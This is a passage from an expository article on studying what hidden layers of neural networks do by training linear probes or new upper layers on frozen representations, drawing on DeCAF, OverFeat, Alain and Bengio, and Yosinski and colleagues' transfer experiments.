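# Inferring what a hidden layer does by reusing its frozen representations on new tasks

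## Layers, frozen representations and new tasks

Researchers can study what a hidden layer of a neural network does by using its output to solve a problem the network was not trained on. Suppose a network has learned to name the objects in photographs. An experimenter cuts it in the middle, keeps the lower part unchanged, and tries to tell kitchens from churches using only the numbers that come out at the cut. If this works well, those numbers contain information that is useful for more than naming objects. If it works better at some depths than at others, the differences are evidence about what each layer does. Researchers have interpreted such comparisons this way since about 2014, mostly to support the view that early layers detect simple local patterns and later layers respond to whole objects and meanings.

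The same operation is also ordinary engineering practice. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common use of foundation models, the large networks that developers train on broad data and others then adapt. An engineer leaves the large network unchanged, trains a small model on its outputs, and needs only the small model to work. Someone studying the large network has the harder task of working out what that success reveals about the layer that produced the outputs.

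### A network cut at layer 5

A neural network is a chain of simpler functions called layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them in weighted sums, applies a nonlinear operation such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes on a new list. The adjustable numbers in those sums are the layer's weights. The list a layer produces for a given input is its representation of that input. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the final output.

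The network studied in *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) is a convenient running example. It passes a 224-by-224-pixel image through eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. The last three are fully connected, so each output number can depend on every input number. A cut at layer 5 therefore separates the convolutional layers from the fully connected ones. Layer 8 produces a probability for each of 1,000 object categories.

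Training sets the weights. Each step runs labelled photographs through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the output probabilities depart from the correct labels), and adjusts the weights of all eight layers slightly to lower the loss. Over many steps, the network becomes good at naming objects. People choose the number and sizes of the layers, but nobody specifies what layer 5 should compute, so researchers have to investigate its role.

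Here the source task, which the network originally learned, is naming objects, and the target task is recognising scenes. A suitable dataset is MIT-67, which has 15,620 photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene, from bakeries to operating rooms. *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) used it with a network trained on objects. The experimenter discards layers 6 to 8, freezes layers 1 to 5 (keeps their weights fixed), and trains a small new model, called the readout or probe, to predict the scene from the layer 5 representation.

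The alternative to freezing is fine-tuning, in which the copied weights keep changing as they train on the target task. An engineer's choice between the two depends largely on data. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) points out that fine-tuning many weights on a small target dataset risks overfitting, or fitting the accidents of the training examples. For inferring what a layer does, freezing matters because it stops the network from rearranging its internal representations to suit the new task, as *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) explains. If the weights changed, the score would describe the altered layer 5 instead of the original.

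The readout is usually a linear classifier. For each of the 67 scenes, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, then predicts the scene with the largest sum. Information that such a readout can recover is called linearly decodable. Experimenters keep the readout simple because a large nonlinear one could itself compute much of what is needed to recognise scenes, and they would then credit layer 5 with something the readout had computed.

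### The procedure

In its basic form the test has six steps.

1. Run every photograph in the target dataset through the frozen network.
2. Store the output of layer *k* for each photograph, together with its scene label.
3. Fit a readout on the stored outputs of the training photographs.
4. Score the readout on held-out photographs that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every *k*, with a fresh readout each time and the same division into training and held-out examples.
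6. Plot the scores against depth, which gives the layer profile, and compare the profile with baselines.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares its linear readouts to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Each readout measures the network at one location without affecting it. Fitting a linear readout with the usual loss is a convex problem, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a low score is unlikely to be due to the starting point of the search.

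The score is easy to write down. Adapting the notation of Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, let *f* be the source network, fₖ(x) the representation of input *x* at layer *k*, gₖ the readout fitted to that layer, and z the correct target label. With *n* held-out examples, the score of layer *k* on target task *T* is

Sₖ(T) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[gₖ(fₖ(xᵢ)) = zᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the readout's answer matches the label and 0 if it does not. This is plain accuracy, though other measures can take its place. The layer profile is the sequence S₁(T), S₂(T), and so on. Belinkov writes the score as a function of four things: the readout, the source network, the source dataset and the target dataset. That is worth remembering whenever a score appears as if it were a fixed property of a layer, since changing any of the four can change it.

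A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. With 67 scenes in equal numbers, random guessing would be right about 1.5% of the time. If the numbers were unequal, always choosing the most common scene would do somewhat better. A more demanding comparison is the untrained baseline, which has the same architecture with random weights and is read in the same way. A network trained directly on scenes, with no frozen part, gives an idea of how much higher the score could be. Experimenters can also compare layers with each other. For example, Odonnat and colleagues report the gain of each location over the final layer, in percentage points.

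Some practical choices in step 2 also affect the profile. The outputs of early layers in image networks can be enormous. Alain and Bengio mention a few million numbers per image in the first layers of the image network Inception v3, enough for a single readout to take up several gigabytes. They suggest keeping a random subset of the numbers or pooling them over positions in the image. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models, each layer outputs one vector per token (a piece of text or a patch of image), and experimenters often average these into one. All these shortcuts discard information, possibly more at some depths than at others, so a difference between layers 2 and 5 may partly reflect the averaging.

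### Layers, units and directions

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) divides explanations of deep networks into three kinds. Some explain processing, or why a particular input leads to a particular output, and resemble the execution trace of a computer program. Others explain representation, or what information the network contains, and resemble a description of the program's data structures. The third kind is produced by networks designed to explain their own behaviour. The paper classifies testing a layer on new tasks as an explanation of representation.

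Gilpin and colleagues write that one can understand a layer by testing how well it helps to solve problems other than the one the network originally learned, and they give the work of Razavian and colleagues as an example. Working with whole layers keeps the description of a network short. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, performs about ten billion arithmetic operations on a single image, but those operations fall into roughly 100 layers, which form a series of bottlenecks for the data. Giving each layer one score therefore summarizes the computation in about 100 numbers.

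The taxonomy also includes two levels of analysis finer than the layer. The first concerns single units, which are individual neurons or filters. Network dissection, for example, measures how well a unit's activity matches the image regions that people have labelled with a concept, such as an object, part, texture or colour. The second concerns directions, which are weighted combinations of units. Concept activation vectors, for example, are directions that line up with a concept a person can name.

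A linear readout on layer 5 learns one direction for each scene, so a high score for kitchens means that some direction in layer 5 separates kitchens from the rest. There may be no single unit that does so, because the information may be spread over hundreds of units. A transfer test on the whole layer can therefore detect information that a search through single units misses, but it doesn't show where in the layer that information is.

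Gilpin and colleagues also note that one evaluates explanations of this type by performance on a substitute task. A scene score for layer 5 measures how well the layer's representations support scene recognition. It does not predict which object name the original network will give to any photograph, so it is limited evidence about the layer's "role".

### Three meanings of "role"

What a hidden layer "does" can mean at least three things: what information it makes available, what it adds to the layer before it, and what later layers use. Much confusion about transfer results comes from measuring what information is available and reporting it as what later layers use.

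Availability is not quite the same as information. A layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and nothing else, so it cannot contain information about the image that was absent one step earlier. Alain and Bengio state this through the data processing inequality. If X is the input, Y an earlier representation and Z a later one computed from Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. By this measure the raw pixels are the best representation of all, which is useless as an account of what layers are for. What can improve with depth is the format. Their illustration is a photograph of a lion printed as a page of hexadecimal code: the code holds everything in the picture, and no one reading it would run away in time.

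Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, base their classification of the whole subject on this difference, distinguishing representations as information, as usable, and as used. Linear decoding is their standard example of the second category. It assumes that certain information matters (the scene) and that a certain format counts as usable (whatever a linear readout can exploit), and it tests both assumptions together. If decoding fails, layer 5 might lack information about scenes, or might hold it in a form that a linear readout cannot use.

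The difference Sₖ(T) − Sₖ₋₁(T) can be a misleading measure of what layer k adds, because a layer may make some information easier to read while discarding other information. In an invented example with 100 held-out photographs, a scene-recognition readout gets 40 right from layer 4 and 35 right from layer 5. The difference is −5, so layer 5 seems to contribute nothing to the task. But a readout given both representations gets 55 right, 15 more than with layer 4 alone, so layer 5 has made usable some information that was not usable in layer 4. The difference does not show this gain because layer 5 has also lost some of what layer 4 offered.

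Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turn this reasoning into a method. For a baseline representation B, which can be an earlier layer, and a representation R under study, they compute

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

where the brackets join two lists of numbers end to end and 0 is a list of zeros that keeps the two readouts the same size. Tenney and colleagues use a cumulative version, in which one readout sees all layers up to *k*, another sees all layers up to *k* − 1, and the difference between their scores belongs to layer *k*. Both measures need more than the ordinary layer profile, so a rise or fall in the profile is at best indirect evidence of what a layer adds.

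A transfer score cannot measure the remaining meaning, use by later layers. In the running example, the experimenter discarded layers 6 to 8 to compute the scene score of layer 5. Replacing the weights in those three layers with random numbers after training would not change the score, so the score cannot show what those layers do. Belinkov makes the same point about readouts in general, noting that the experimenter trains the network and the readout separately and that the analysis leaves out the original task.

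A linear readout of layer 5 may find scene information that layers 6 to 8 ignore, left over from earlier processing. It may also miss information that those layers extract by nonlinear steps. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) therefore treats the accuracy of a linear readout as a measure of what is linearly accessible, separate from whether the full network uses it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts a similar distinction from philosophy. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity represents a feature for a task only if it carries information about the feature and the system uses that information to perform the task. A transfer score bears only on the first condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, accepts readouts as a way to establish that information is present, compare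 layers and generate hypotheses. It lists claims about what the model uses among the inappropriate conclusions.

A transfer score directly measures only how much information about the target task a layer makes available to a particular kind of readout. That is enough for engineering because, as Baker and colleagues observe, reusing a network requires only that it contain the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it.

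### Why a new task tells more than the source task

An experimenter could fit readouts to the original object labels instead of scene labels, as Alain and Bengio do, but part of the result is known in advance. Layer 8 of the example network is itself a linear classifier that reads layer 7 and names objects, so a linear readout on layer 7 for the same labels repeats the network's last step, and its success shows only that training worked. Scores on the original labels are more interesting for earlier layers, because the loss is applied directly to the network's output and, in Alain and Bengio's account, any linear separation of the classes in earlier layers is a by-product. Even there, the scores measure only progress towards the answer the network was trained to give.

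The loss did not use scene labels, so training did not reward layer 5, or any other layer, for separating bakeries from libraries. Nothing in the set-up determines which layer should have the highest scene score either. A good score is therefore a finding about what the layer learned while the network was trained for another task. Donahue and colleagues reason this way when they say that a strong visual feature should group indoor and outdoor images separately, although nothing in the training models that distinction.

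How much a new task reveals about a layer depends on how different it is from the original task. Stoves suggest kitchens and pews suggest churches, so a layer that had kept only object identities would still do fairly well at recognizing scenes. Yosinski and colleagues define features learned on task A as general to the extent that they can be used for another task B, which makes generality depend on how similar A and B are. Features useful mainly for task A are specific. Both terms describe a layer relative to a pair of tasks, so a layer that looks general when B involves indoor scenes may look specific when B involves satellite images or handwriting.

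Finding scene information in layer 5 of a network trained only to name objects also doesn't show that training produced it. The information could be there because it helps to name objects, or because it is correlated with something else that does. It could also have been present in the pixels and survived five layers of processing, in which case a network with random weights might preserve much of it too.

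## Fitting a simple classifier to one frozen layer of an image network

In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet challenge with an eight-layer network now usually called AlexNet. The challenge asks programs to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, recall that researchers at that year's workshop argued over how far the result would carry over to Pascal VOC, a benchmark on which programs must also locate the objects. Most vision systems still relied on hand-designed features, such as counts of edge directions in small patches of an image. It was unclear whether the new networks had learned anything useful beyond ImageNet. Researchers could test this with little effort by freezing a network and using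 its representations on other tasks.

### DeCAF and the upper layers

Donahue and colleagues trained their own copy of AlexNet, the example network above, and fitted linear classifiers to the frozen outputs of layers 5, 6 and 7. They fitted none to layers 1 to 4, which they thought unlikely to contain a richer semantic representation than the later layers. For the lower layers, they relied on two-dimensional maps of ImageNet photographs. Broad semantic categories formed clear clusters in the map made from layer 6 but not in the one made from the first pooling layer. They considered this consistent with the usual progression from low-level to high-level features, but the maps don't measure how well a linear classifier would perform on the lower layers.

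Their main comparison of layers used Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories, with 30 training images per category. A support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, was 77.1% accurate using layer 5, 84.8% using layer 6 and 83.2% using layer 7. The best result was 86.9%, using layer 6 with dropout, which randomly sets half of the classifier's inputs to zero during fitting. An earlier method that combined five hand-designed features reached 84.3%.

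The choice of classifier also affected the score. On layer 5, replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression, another linear classifier, cut the score from 77.1% to 63.3%, a far larger difference than the one between layers 6 and 7. Layer 5 of this architecture outputs 9,216 numbers per image, and the classifier had only about 3,000 training images, so part of layer 5's low score may be due to overfitting rather than a lack of usable information.

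Layers 6 and 7 also performed similarly on other tasks. On SUN-397, a set of 397 kinds of scene, logistic regression scored 40.9% from layer 6 and 40.8% from layer 7, while the support vector machine did slightly better with layer 7. The best earlier method had reached 38.0%. Another test introduced a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training and test data. The classifier learned office objects from one kind of photograph and had to name them in webcam pictures. Layer 7 did better when the training pictures were product photographs from Amazon (53.9% against 52.2%), and layer 6 did better when they came from a digital SLR camera (91.5% against 89.2%). A standard hand-designed feature scored 11.1% with the Amazon pictures and 38.8% with the SLR pictures.

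In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) reported readout scores for the lower layers of a modified AlexNet with smaller first-layer filters. They removed the few photographs from the network's training set that also appeared in the Caltech datasets. On Caltech-101, a support vector machine scored 44.8% from layer 1, then 66.2%, 72.3%, 76.6% and 86.2% from layers 2 to 5, and 85.5% from layer 7. On the larger Caltech-256, it scored 24.6% from layer 1, 65.6% from layer 5 and 71.7% from layer 7.

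Zeiler and Fergus took this as evidence that deeper layers learn increasingly powerful features. But both target tasks consist of naming objects, which the network had already learned to do. Accuracy that rises with depth on such tasks could mean that deeper features are more powerful in general, or just that they are closer to object names. Distinguishing these explanations requires target tasks that are less like the source task.

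### OverFeat and a wider range of tasks

Razavian and colleagues noted that earlier studies had covered only a small number of tasks, and they chose tasks that moved gradually away from object classification. They started with other photographs of objects, then moved to indoor scenes, bird and flower species, attributes such as "is furry" or "has glasses", and finally retrieval, which means finding other pictures of a particular thing.

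Razavian and colleagues used a network that had already been trained on the ImageNet categories. Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013), in *OverFeat*, had built it along the lines of AlexNet and released it as a feature extractor in two versions, one fast and one more accurate. Razavian and colleagues took the larger version and used the output of its first fully connected layer. This is layer 22 in the OverFeat software, which counts rectification (replacing negative values with zero) and pooling (here, taking the maximum over neighbouring positions) as separate layers. Counting only layers with weights, it is the seventh of nine, going by the dimensions that Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues (2014) give in *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation*. They resized each image to 221 by 221 pixels, took the layer's 4,096 output values, and rescaled this vector to length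 one.

The readout was a linear support vector machine. To separate kitchens from churches, let xᵢ be the 4,096 numbers for training image *i*, and let yᵢ be +1 for a kitchen and −1 for a church. The machine looks for a list of weights **w** that minimises

½‖**w**‖² + C · Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ **w**·xᵢ, 0)

The sign of the weighted sum **w**·xᵢ gives the predicted class, with positive values meaning kitchen. A kitchen with a sum of 1 or more has zero loss. One with a sum of 0.4 is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, so its loss is 0.6. One with a sum of −2 has a loss of 3. The term ½‖**w**‖² penalises large weights, which is equivalent to favouring a wide empty margin between the two classes. The constant C sets how heavily violations of the margin count, and the experimenters chose it separately for each dataset by cross-validation. With more than two classes, they fitted one machine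 to every pair and predicted the class with the most votes, which required 2,211 machines for 67 kinds of scene. Where one photograph could carry several labels, they fitted one machine per label.

An augmented version of the experiment turned each photograph into 16 (the original, five crops, two rotations, and the mirror images of all eight) and summed the responses to them at test time. It also squared each of the 4,096 numbers while keeping its sign. Squaring is nonlinear, so strictly speaking the augmented scores no longer measure what is linearly decodable from the layer's own output.

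The table compares both versions with the best competing method that Razavian and colleagues list, excluding those that used convolutional networks. Mean average precision is higher when a readout ranks the true examples of each class above the rest. The area under the curve is the chance that a true example ranks above a false one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Target task | Measure | Plain | Augmented | Best rival |
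|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Pascal VOC 2007, 20 classes) | mean average precision | 73.9 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Indoor scenes (MIT-67) | accuracy | 58.4 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| Birds (200 species) | accuracy | 53.3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| Flowers (102 categories) | accuracy | 74.7 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Object attributes (64) | area under the curve | 89.0 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Attributes of people (9) | mean average precision | 70.8 | 73.0 | 69.9 |

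The best competing system for birds used annotations of body parts, and the best for flowers used outlines separating the flower from its background, while the frozen layer used neither. Although it was trained to classify objects, the layer did nearly as well as systems that specialists had built for each task, and beat them once the experimenters augmented the images. The paper therefore concluded that any new recognition method should have to outperform a frozen network with a simple classifier on top.

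### Did the frozen layer win "in each case"?

Later accounts overstated the result. In their survey, Gilpin and colleagues list birds, scenes, attributes and object localization, and write that "in each case" a simple model on the frozen representation beat the state of the art. The plain version lost on scenes, birds and flowers. The augmented version beat methods without convolutional networks on all three, but on birds it scored below a system that combined DeCAF features with part annotations (65.0%). On object attributes the overall score was well ahead, but a rival method scored 90.2 against the augmented version's 84.9 in the harder test of recognising attributes across categories.

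The frozen layer did worse at retrieval, where the experimenters fitted no classifier and only measured distances between representations. The plain version scored below the best competing method on all five datasets, with 32.2 against 81.7 on photographs of Oxford buildings. After the experimenters added a search over parts of each image and several processing steps, the frozen layer led on three datasets but still trailed on Oxford buildings and sculptures.

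Razavian and colleagues say they ran no detection experiments and are repeating a localization result from Girshick and colleagues, who used a different network. Girshick's system proposes about 2,000 regions in an image, stretches each to the network's input size, runs it through AlexNet, and applies one support vector machine per class. With frozen weights, it reached a mean average precision of 44.2 on Pascal VOC 2007 from layer 5, 46.2 from layer 6 and 44.7 from layer 7, while a widely used method built on hand-designed features scored 33.7. Layer 7, which holds 29% of the network's weights, was therefore unnecessary for this task.

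The frozen layer was still useful for many tasks, but wins and losses against rivals are a poor guide to how general a layer is. If generality simply declined with distance from the source task, the plain version's lead should have shrunk down the table. Instead it went from 2.8 points on Pascal objects to −5.6 on scenes and +15.3 on object attributes. Much of that variation must come from differences in how strong the rivals were.

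### Accuracy by layer in OverFeat

Comparing layers on a single task avoids the problem of comparing against rival methods. Razavian and colleagues did this on Pascal VOC by fitting a support vector machine to the output of each OverFeat layer. Precision rose with depth, apart from small dips, until the last two fully connected layers, where it fell. Individual object classes showed the same pattern.

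When the score is measured after every small operation, it dips at the rectifying steps because rectification discards information. For example, both −0.1 and −3 become 0. Later gains can still depend on these steps, because it takes nonlinear operations such as rectification and pooling to make new distinctions linearly decodable. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so a linear readout placed after a convolution can't compute anything that it couldn't, in principle, have computed immediately before it. If the score rises after a convolution, the convolution has transformed the numbers in a way that helps a readout fitted to limited data.

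The fall at the end fits Razavian and colleagues' explanation that deeper layers may become more specific to the source task and its images, so that the best representation for another problem lies somewhere in the middle. Yosinski and colleagues likewise argue that features must change from general to specific at some point before the output. Surprisingly, the fall appears on Pascal VOC, the target closest to the source. Razavian and colleagues describe ImageNet as more or less a superset of Pascal VOC.

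In a follow-up from the same group, Azizpour and colleagues repeated the comparison with AlexNet. This time the last layer, the 1,000 category scores, worked best for Pascal VOC. Layer 7 was best for indoor scenes and object attributes, and layer 6 for tasks further from the original training task. The general pattern supports the idea that layers become more specialised with depth, since performance on more distant tasks peaked at earlier layers. But on the same target task, performance dropped at the end of OverFeat and not at the end of AlexNet, so the drop cannot be a fixed property of final layers. Network size may partly explain the difference. Azizpour and colleagues found that the wider OverFeat network did worse than smaller ones on retrieval, which they attributed to over-specialisation. But they compared layers only in AlexNet, so that comparison does not test this explanation.

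### Reading every layer for the source classes

Alain and Bengio trained their readouts to predict the labels the network was trained on. For ResNet-50, a much deeper ImageNet classifier, they fitted readouts to the input and the output of each of its 16 residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its own input. These readouts classified images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

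The error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, to 0.77 after the eighth block. Alain and Bengio had wondered whether successive blocks keep refining one representation or change it more fundamentally at certain points, such as where the image gets smaller and the number of channels (the separate feature maps in a layer's output) grows. The gradual decline looks more like refinement, although the representation could also change greatly without affecting the error.

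Pooling each channel over all positions in the image kept the readouts small, leaving one number per channel. But ResNet-50 has 256 channels in its early blocks and 2,048 in its last three, so later readouts had more numbers to work with, which complicates the comparison between layers. If the raw input was pooled the same way, its readout had only three numbers, one per colour, and its error of 0.99 would reveal very little about the pixels. Readout size does not explain the whole trend, because the error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across blocks 8 to 13, which all have 1,024 channels.

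For Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, the researchers kept 1,000 randomly chosen numbers at each of 17 locations. After about two weeks of training, the readouts' error again declined smoothly with depth. The researchers admit that the sampling favoured some layers, since 1,000 numbers out of 4,000 is a much better sample than 1,000 out of 426,320. They also used the readouts to examine a side branch that the network's designers had attached to help with training, and found that its error was slightly lower than the main output's early in training.

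Profiles like these are useful for diagnosis because steady improvement is not guaranteed. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers, deliberately deeper than needed, to recognise handwritten digits, and added a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the readouts showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half, which the final accuracy alone would not have revealed.

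### Why the two profiles can differ

Alain and Bengio found improvement almost all the way up, and Razavian and colleagues found a decline near the end. These results are compatible because the readouts were trained to predict different things. Consider two photographs of the same model of chair, one in a kitchen and one in a church. Training on object names encourages late layers to represent the two photographs almost identically, which leaves a scene readout little information for distinguishing the rooms. The loss does not require late layers to discard the setting, but it does not encourage them to keep it either, except where the setting helps to identify the object.

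The two studies also used different networks, so comparing them directly proves little. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) provide a cleaner comparison in *Split-Brain Autoencoders*, although they were testing a new training method. They fitted linear classifiers to each of the five convolutional layers of AlexNet-style networks, resizing each layer's output so that every classifier received between 9,200 and 9,600 numbers. The classifiers sorted images into either the 1,000 ImageNet categories or the 205 scene categories of the Places dataset. All figures are accuracies in percent.

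| What the network learned | What the readout names | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | ImageNet objects | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet objects | Places scenes | 22.7 | 34.8 | 38.4 | 39.4 | 38.7 |
| Places scenes | Places scenes | 22.1 | 35.1 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Missing colour or brightness | ImageNet objects | 17.7 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 | 32.8 |

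The top two rows describe the same frozen weights, but performance on objects rises through layer 5, while performance on scenes peaks at layer 4. The drop from 39.4 to 38.7 is small and would be weak evidence on its own, but the third row makes the case much stronger. A network trained on scenes keeps improving on scenes through layer 5, so the layer's position and size don't make it unsuitable for scenes. The labels a network was trained on make little difference to its performance on scenes in the early layers, and more in the later ones. The object network is ahead by 0.6 points at layer 1, then the scene network leads by 0.3, 1.8, 3.9 and 5.9 points at layers 2 to 5.

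The network in the last row was trained without object labels. One half learned to predict an image's colours from its brightness, and the other half learned the reverse. Naming ImageNet objects is a new task for this network, and its profile peaks at layer 3. The climb through layer 5 in the top row therefore doesn't come from using ImageNet objects as the target. It appears when the readout is trained to predict what the network itself learned to produce.

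### What a single layer's score leaves open

A linear classifier reached 58.4% on indoor scenes using OverFeat's layer 22, which shows that a good deal of information about scenes can be read linearly from that layer. Earlier layers may have computed most of this information, so the result does not show that layer 22 itself computes the type of room. In the detection experiments of Girshick and colleagues, layer 5 scored 44.2 points, compared with 46.2 for layer 6, while using only 6% of the network's weights.

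The readout procedure also affects the score. Augmentation raised the result on scenes by 10.6 points without changing the network's weights. The architecture can affect the score too, even without training. Donahue and colleagues mention in a footnote that the same features with random weights performed about as well as traditional hand-designed ones, and Alain and Bengio found untrained layers useful for recognising digits.

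A low frozen score also doesn't mean that a layer is in the wrong place to help. In the detection experiments, layer 7 scored lower than layer 6 while the weights stayed frozen. When Girshick and colleagues fine-tuned the network on Pascal VOC, layer 7 rose from 44.7 to 54.2 and overtook layer 6, which reached 53.1. Layer 7 had scored lower because of what it had learned from ImageNet.

Azizpour and colleagues give perhaps the clearest warning against inferring a layer's role from its position. They compared the first fully connected layer of a network trained on ImageNet with the same layer of a network trained on Places. The Places network was better at classifying indoor scenes (69.3 versus 64.9) but far worse at distinguishing cat and dog breeds (49.9 versus 78.4).

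## Copying frozen lower layers into a new network and training the rest

A linear classifier does badly on layer 1 or 2 of an image network, but the original network passes layer 2's output through six more layers rather than straight to a linear classifier. Yosinski and colleagues therefore added new upper layers above each frozen layer and trained them on the target task. If the rebuilt network does as well as one trained on the target task from the start, the frozen layers have kept what that task needs.

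The first layer of an image network almost always learns to detect edges and blobs of colour, whether the network is trained with object labels or without any, while the last layer is specific to the classes the network is trained to recognise. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to know where features change from general to specific, and how suddenly.

### Two networks and four kinds of copy

Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each. They trained one eight-layer AlexNet-style network, baseA, on A and another, baseB, on B. To test layer 3, they copied layers 1 to 3 of baseA into a new network, froze them, gave layers 4 to 8 random starting weights, and trained those layers on B. They called this network A3B. They built such networks for every number of copied layers *n* from 1 to 7, both with layers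 from baseA and training on B, and with layers from baseB and training on A.

A3B differs from baseB in two ways. Its lower layers learned another task, and its upper layers had to learn on top of frozen lower layers. If A3B scores lower than baseB, the copied layers may be specific to A, or the freezing itself may have lowered the score. The control network B3B, which Yosinski and colleagues call a "selffer", differs from baseB only in the second way. Its frozen layers are copied from baseB, and its new upper layers are trained on B from scratch.

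Both networks also have fine-tuned versions, marked with a plus sign. All four kinds train on B.

| Network | Source of the lower *n* layers | Copied layers during training on B |
|---|---|---|
| BnB | baseB | frozen |
| BnB⁺ | baseB | fine-tuned |
| AnB | baseA | frozen |
| AnB⁺ | baseA | fine-tuned |

### Dividing the loss in two

Let acc be accuracy on held-out photographs from B. Subtracting and adding acc(BnB) splits the total loss into two parts:

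acc(baseB) − acc(AnB) = [acc(baseB) − acc(BnB)] + [acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)]

total loss = lost co-adaptation + specificity

The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

| Layers copied | baseB | BnB | AnB | Total loss | Lost co-adaptation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 54 | 52 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | 51 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The BnB column shows that most of the loss at layer 4 is unrelated to A. Without that column, layers 4 and 7 would seem about equally specific to A.

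When BnB scores lower than baseB, training from new random weights has failed to find upper layers as good as baseB's originals, which would still work with the frozen layers. Yosinski and colleagues explain this by co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers that train together come to depend on each other in complicated ways, and the upper layers cannot relearn their part while the lower layers stay fixed.

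The equation is simple arithmetic, but interpreting its second part as specificity assumes that retraining the upper layers lowers performance as much in AnB as in BnB. In AnB, those layers must learn B from features made for A, which could make training harder than in BnB. Any resulting drop in performance would count as specificity, even if the frozen layers contained all the necessary information.

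### What happened at each layer

baseB named 62.5% of the held-out photographs correctly. BnB did equally well with one or two copied layers. It did worse with three to six, especially four and five, and was nearly back to the base level at six and seven. With only one or two layers left to train, relearning is apparently easy enough to succeed.

AnB also lost almost nothing at layers 1 and 2. This was expected for layer 1, which detects edges and colours, but layer 2 was also general. The score dipped slightly at layer 3 and fell further at layers 4 to 7. Compared with BnB, most of the drop at layers 3 to 5 is due to lost co-adaptation, and most of the drop at layers 6 and 7 is due to specificity. The transition from general to specific is therefore gradual, and most of it comes later than one would conclude from the AnB scores alone.

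Results without this control are harder to interpret. *On the benefits of self-taught learning for brain decoding* (2022) describes a network whose convolutional layers learned to reconstruct brain images and were then reused to classify them. Freezing two to four of those layers left accuracy at 86%, while freezing all five lowered it to 80%, which the study attributes to specific features in the fifth layer. That may well be correct, but freezing the fifth layer also left only the final dense layer to train, and the two accuracies cannot show how much of the drop this caused.

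A random split of ImageNet's categories produces two similar tasks. For instance, it divides the 13 members of the cat family about evenly, so both networks learn to recognise cats. Yosinski and colleagues also made a split in which the tasks differed as much as ImageNet allows, with 551 man-made categories in one and 449 natural categories in the other. They sorted most categories using an existing hierarchy of concepts and assigned the remaining 68 by hand, putting pizza with the man-made things and volcanoes with the natural ones.

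With seven copied layers, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for the random splits and 25 for the split between man-made and natural categories. They reported no selffer networks for the man-made/natural split, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the 25-point loss came from specificity. It was probably most of it, since BnB was almost back to the base level at layer 7 in the random splits. Layers copied between the man-made and natural categories still did better than layers with random weights.

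When the copied layers were fine-tuned rather than frozen, BnB⁺ performed about as well as baseB, so fine-tuning removes the co-adaptation problem. AnB⁺ did better than baseB, by 1.6 points on average over all seven layers and by 2.1 points with five or more copied. It also beat BnB⁺, which trained for just as long, by 1.4 points, so longer training does not explain the gain. Some of what the network learned from the photographs in A evidently survived 450,000 further training steps on B.

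This is useful to engineers, but it makes fine-tuned scores a poor guide to what a layer has learned. Copying more layers helped slightly when the copied layers could keep learning, but hurt performance when they were frozen. A researcher looking only at AnB⁺ would find no sign that layers 6 and 7 had become specific to A.

All these numbers come from one architecture and four random splits, plus the single split into man-made and natural categories. Each network took about nine and a half days to train on the hardware of the time, so there are few runs per layer, which is why Yosinski and colleagues averaged the fine-tuning gains over several layers. Overfitting is less of a worry than it was for the small Caltech-101 dataset. In a supplementary test, reducing the ImageNet training set from 1,300 to 1,000 photographs per class lowered the full network's accuracy only from 55.2% to 54.1%.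 But the co-adaptation problem's location in the middle layers could easily be specific to AlexNet.

### The same test on networks that solve equations

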